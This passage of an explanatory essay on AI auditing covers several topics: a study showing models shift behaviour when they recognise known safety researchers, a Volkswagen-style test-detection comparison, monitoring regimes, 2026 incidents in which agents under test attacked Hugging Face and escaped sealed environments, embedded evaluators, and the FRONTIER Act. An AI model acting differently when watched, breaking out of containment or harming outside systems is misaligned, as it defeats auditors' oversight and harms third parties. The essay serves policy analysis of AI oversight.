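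The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from several developers. Confidence fell in 22 of them, and the fall was statistically significant in 16. Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. GLM-4.6 did so in 64 per cent of cases and Claude Opus 4.5 in 30 per cent. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3 per cent of cases, although their behaviour still shifted. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception among recent models, at 63 per cent. An auditor will therefore usually find no sign in a new model's reasoning that it has recognised her, even if it has.

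This study is a warning, but it does not prove danger. It mostly measured what models said about themselves, and Zhong and colleagues found nothing obviously harmful. But well-known safety researchers, the kind of people who audit models, had the largest effects. Many tests also use invented names and companies, so they could miss behaviour that depends on a real person's identity.

Volkswagen is the obvious comparison. In 2015 American regulators announced that the company's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the higher road emissions by driving cars with measuring equipment on board. The EU has since added a road test to its laboratory test.

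Volkswagen's engineers designed the cheating, so investigators could look for the code and prosecutors could charge the people responsible. Zhong and colleagues think it unlikely that developers deliberately trained their models to treat particular people differently. If so, the behaviour emerged in training, and there is no specific code for investigators to find and nobody for prosecutors to deter.

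The road test transfers better to AI models. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told the journalist Jacek Krywko for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026) that auditors need to sample a model when it does not detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that sampling real use can't reveal a problem before it happens. This limitation matters more for a model that might help with a single large attack than for a car, whose excess emissions do their damage gradually. Auditors probably need evidence from both controlled tests and real use, and should be suspicious when the two differ.

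### Replacing the yearly audit

Brundage and colleagues propose three additions to the yearly audit, and a coding assistant can illustrate them.

The auditor reports in March that the assistant cannot carry out a long attack without human help. She attaches *validity conditions* to this finding, such as limiting it to one version of the model, with its present tools and its filters on. In April the developer connects the assistant to a new tool, so the finding lapses and customers can no longer rely on it.

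The new tool also calls for an *event-triggered review*, in which she repeats only the tests whose results the tool could affect. A new model or a serious incident would also call for one. Between reviews, *automated monitoring* sends the assistant a fixed set of questions every day and alerts her if the answers or settings change. This would catch a change that the developer forgot to report.

None of the three is entirely new. American power stations in the federal acid-rain programme have measured the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys continuously since the 1990s and report hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency. When a meter breaks, the operator must fill the gap with high estimates, which rise the more often the meter is out of action. This gives the operator a reason to repair it quickly. An AI regime could copy this rule by treating a period without monitoring records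 as a period without safeguards.

The content of the monitoring is harder to copy from earlier codes. A chimney meter measures one gas known to be harmful, whereas a daily set of questions put to an AI model detects changes only in what the questions cover, and the model may come to recognise the questions.

Developers also use new models internally for weeks or months before release, sometimes with fewer restrictions. Product-safety law is a poor guide to this internal use because it mostly applies when a company puts a product on the market. The rules for laboratories and chemical plants fit better, since a dangerous process can hurt people whether or not the company sells the result.

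### Tests that caused harm

Incidents in the summer of 2026 showed that testing a model could itself be dangerous. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of hacking skill. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the open internet from supposedly sealed test environments and had got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Agents under test also targeted government websites that year, Jefferson Public Radio reported.

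In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that the damage at Hugging Face was minimal. But he worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

Tests have caused disasters before. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. In March 2006, doctors in London gave six healthy volunteers an experimental antibody called TGN1412, one shortly after another, and all six suffered organ failure. They survived, and in 2007 the European Medicines Agency advised researchers to stagger the first doses of risky new drugs to see how one person reacts before treating the next. Testers could apply the same principle to hacking tests by running one agent before a thousand, with someone watching who can stop the test. Unlike the London volunteers, Hugging Face had not agreed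 to take part.

The drug regulators issued their advice within about 18 months. For AI, the new containment rules have so far come mainly from the developers, such as the nested barriers that OpenAI described in November. AI does not yet seem to have a shared standard for containing tests, comparable to the four biosafety levels, that sets the precautions a developer should take before testing a model of a given ability. Writing one would be a good early project for SAFA, the standards body that three of the developers are planning.

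### Embedded evaluators

After these incidents, Amodei proposed on 12 September that developers embed outside evaluators and give them continuing access, much like employees. The evaluators would check whether a developer follows its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both how it trains its models and the finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) lists the practical terms, including a desk, a badge, a company computer and permissions comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams.

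Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and OpenAI soon promised to do the same. OpenAI repeated that commitment in October, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, although Accenture already had a commercial partnership with Anthropic. By November the work had begun, and Amodei wanted a law requiring embedded evaluators (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

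Amodei cites banking as a precedent: American regulators keep examiners in the offices of the largest banks. Nuclear power has a similar arrangement. Congress authorised resident inspectors in 1977, and after Three Mile Island the Nuclear Regulatory Commission expanded the programme so that at least two inspectors worked full-time at each plant.

| | Resident nuclear inspector | On-site bank examiner | Embedded AI evaluator |
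|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | The government | The government or a Federal Reserve Bank | A private company or non-profit |
| Right to enter | By law | By law | By the developer's invitation |
| If the inspector finds a serious danger | The commission can close the plant | Regulators can restrict the bank | The evaluator can tell the company and, within limits, the public |
| Findings | Mostly public | Mostly secret | Public, with redactions |

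Embedded evaluators work on site every day, like inspectors in some other industries, but lack the inspectors' authority. Corporate monitors are a closer precedent. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to American charges in 2017, it had to accept and pay for an outside monitor for three years. He was a private lawyer, but the Department of Justice had to approve him and he reported to it. Embedded evaluators who reported to a regulator would be in a similar position.

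Working alongside a company's staff can also make evaluators less independent. Lilian Edwards, a British law professor, told Krywko that the arrangement is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo imagines evaluators going for Friday drinks with the staff and then finding it hard to criticise their friends. But he also thinks auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents are as useless to them as none.

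This worry has proved justified in banking. In 2009 the finance professor David Beim reviewed supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and found that examiners deferred to the banks. One person told him that capture had set in within three weeks on the job. Nuclear inspectors may miss problems too, since they were at the Davis-Besse plant while acid ate into the reactor's lid.

The nuclear commission limits the danger by moving its inspectors to another plant after seven years at most. AI evaluators would need to move much sooner and have colleagues outside the company check their conclusions. To protect trade secrets, developers have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. That would increase the danger, because an evaluator with a single host has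 more to lose by offending it and nothing to compare it with.

### The dispute over redaction

Amodei promised that embedded evaluators could publish "without editorial control". Anthropic kept the right to remove information that is security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but said it could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Some redaction is justified, because a report that explained how to steal a model would make everyone less safe, so Chiodo went too far in telling Krywko that reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose. But the exception for proprietary information deserves suspicion, because the details of how a company trained a model can be both a trade secret and the reason the model is dangerous.

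Despite the promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publications on 5 October, according to people familiar with the negotiations cited by Reuters. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it does not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

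Anthropic's rule for new firms is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. A company needs time before it can trust a newcomer with secrets, but it could check a report for secrets without having the right to approve the whole text.

A developer can put pressure on outside evaluators without threatening them. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The two organizations also changed the report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was lost, but acknowledged that a fear of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators after future incidents had influenced their drafting and redaction decisions.

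### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would give outside reviewers a legal right of access. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI supports it and describes it as embedding evaluators in developers. The bill's text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), requires "ongoing assessment" and prompt access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but its section on verification does not require anyone to work on the premises.

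The bill has two tiers. Large developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own frameworks, much as in Illinois. Very large ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a federally licensed verifier to judge whether their safety measures are adequate, including for internal use. The verifier would:

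- report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time
- send a new report within seven days of deciding that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds
- alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

The seven-day rule would turn validity conditions into law. Developers would also have to report a loss of control over a model within 72 hours, even if nobody was hurt, which California does not require. The government could read the full reports and decide whether a redaction in the public version went too far. The Secretary could also suspend a model's development, release or internal use. This partly answers Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who argues that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools.

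The bill does not define a sufficient test. Each verifier would propose its own methods when applying for a licence, and officials would approve or reject them and set minimum requirements. This is a reasonable way to start while the science is immature, and a verifier could lose its licence if its methods became obsolete. The standard verifiers must apply is more troubling, because it counts safety measures as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that expects its model to cure diseases could use this to justify a very large risk, and verifiers have no agreed way to measure either the benefits or the risk.

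Developers would still choose and pay their verifiers. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, whereas investors can sue a negligent accountant. The main penalty for careless work would be losing their licence, so the licensing office would be as important as the verifiers. The bill was still before two House committees in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027.
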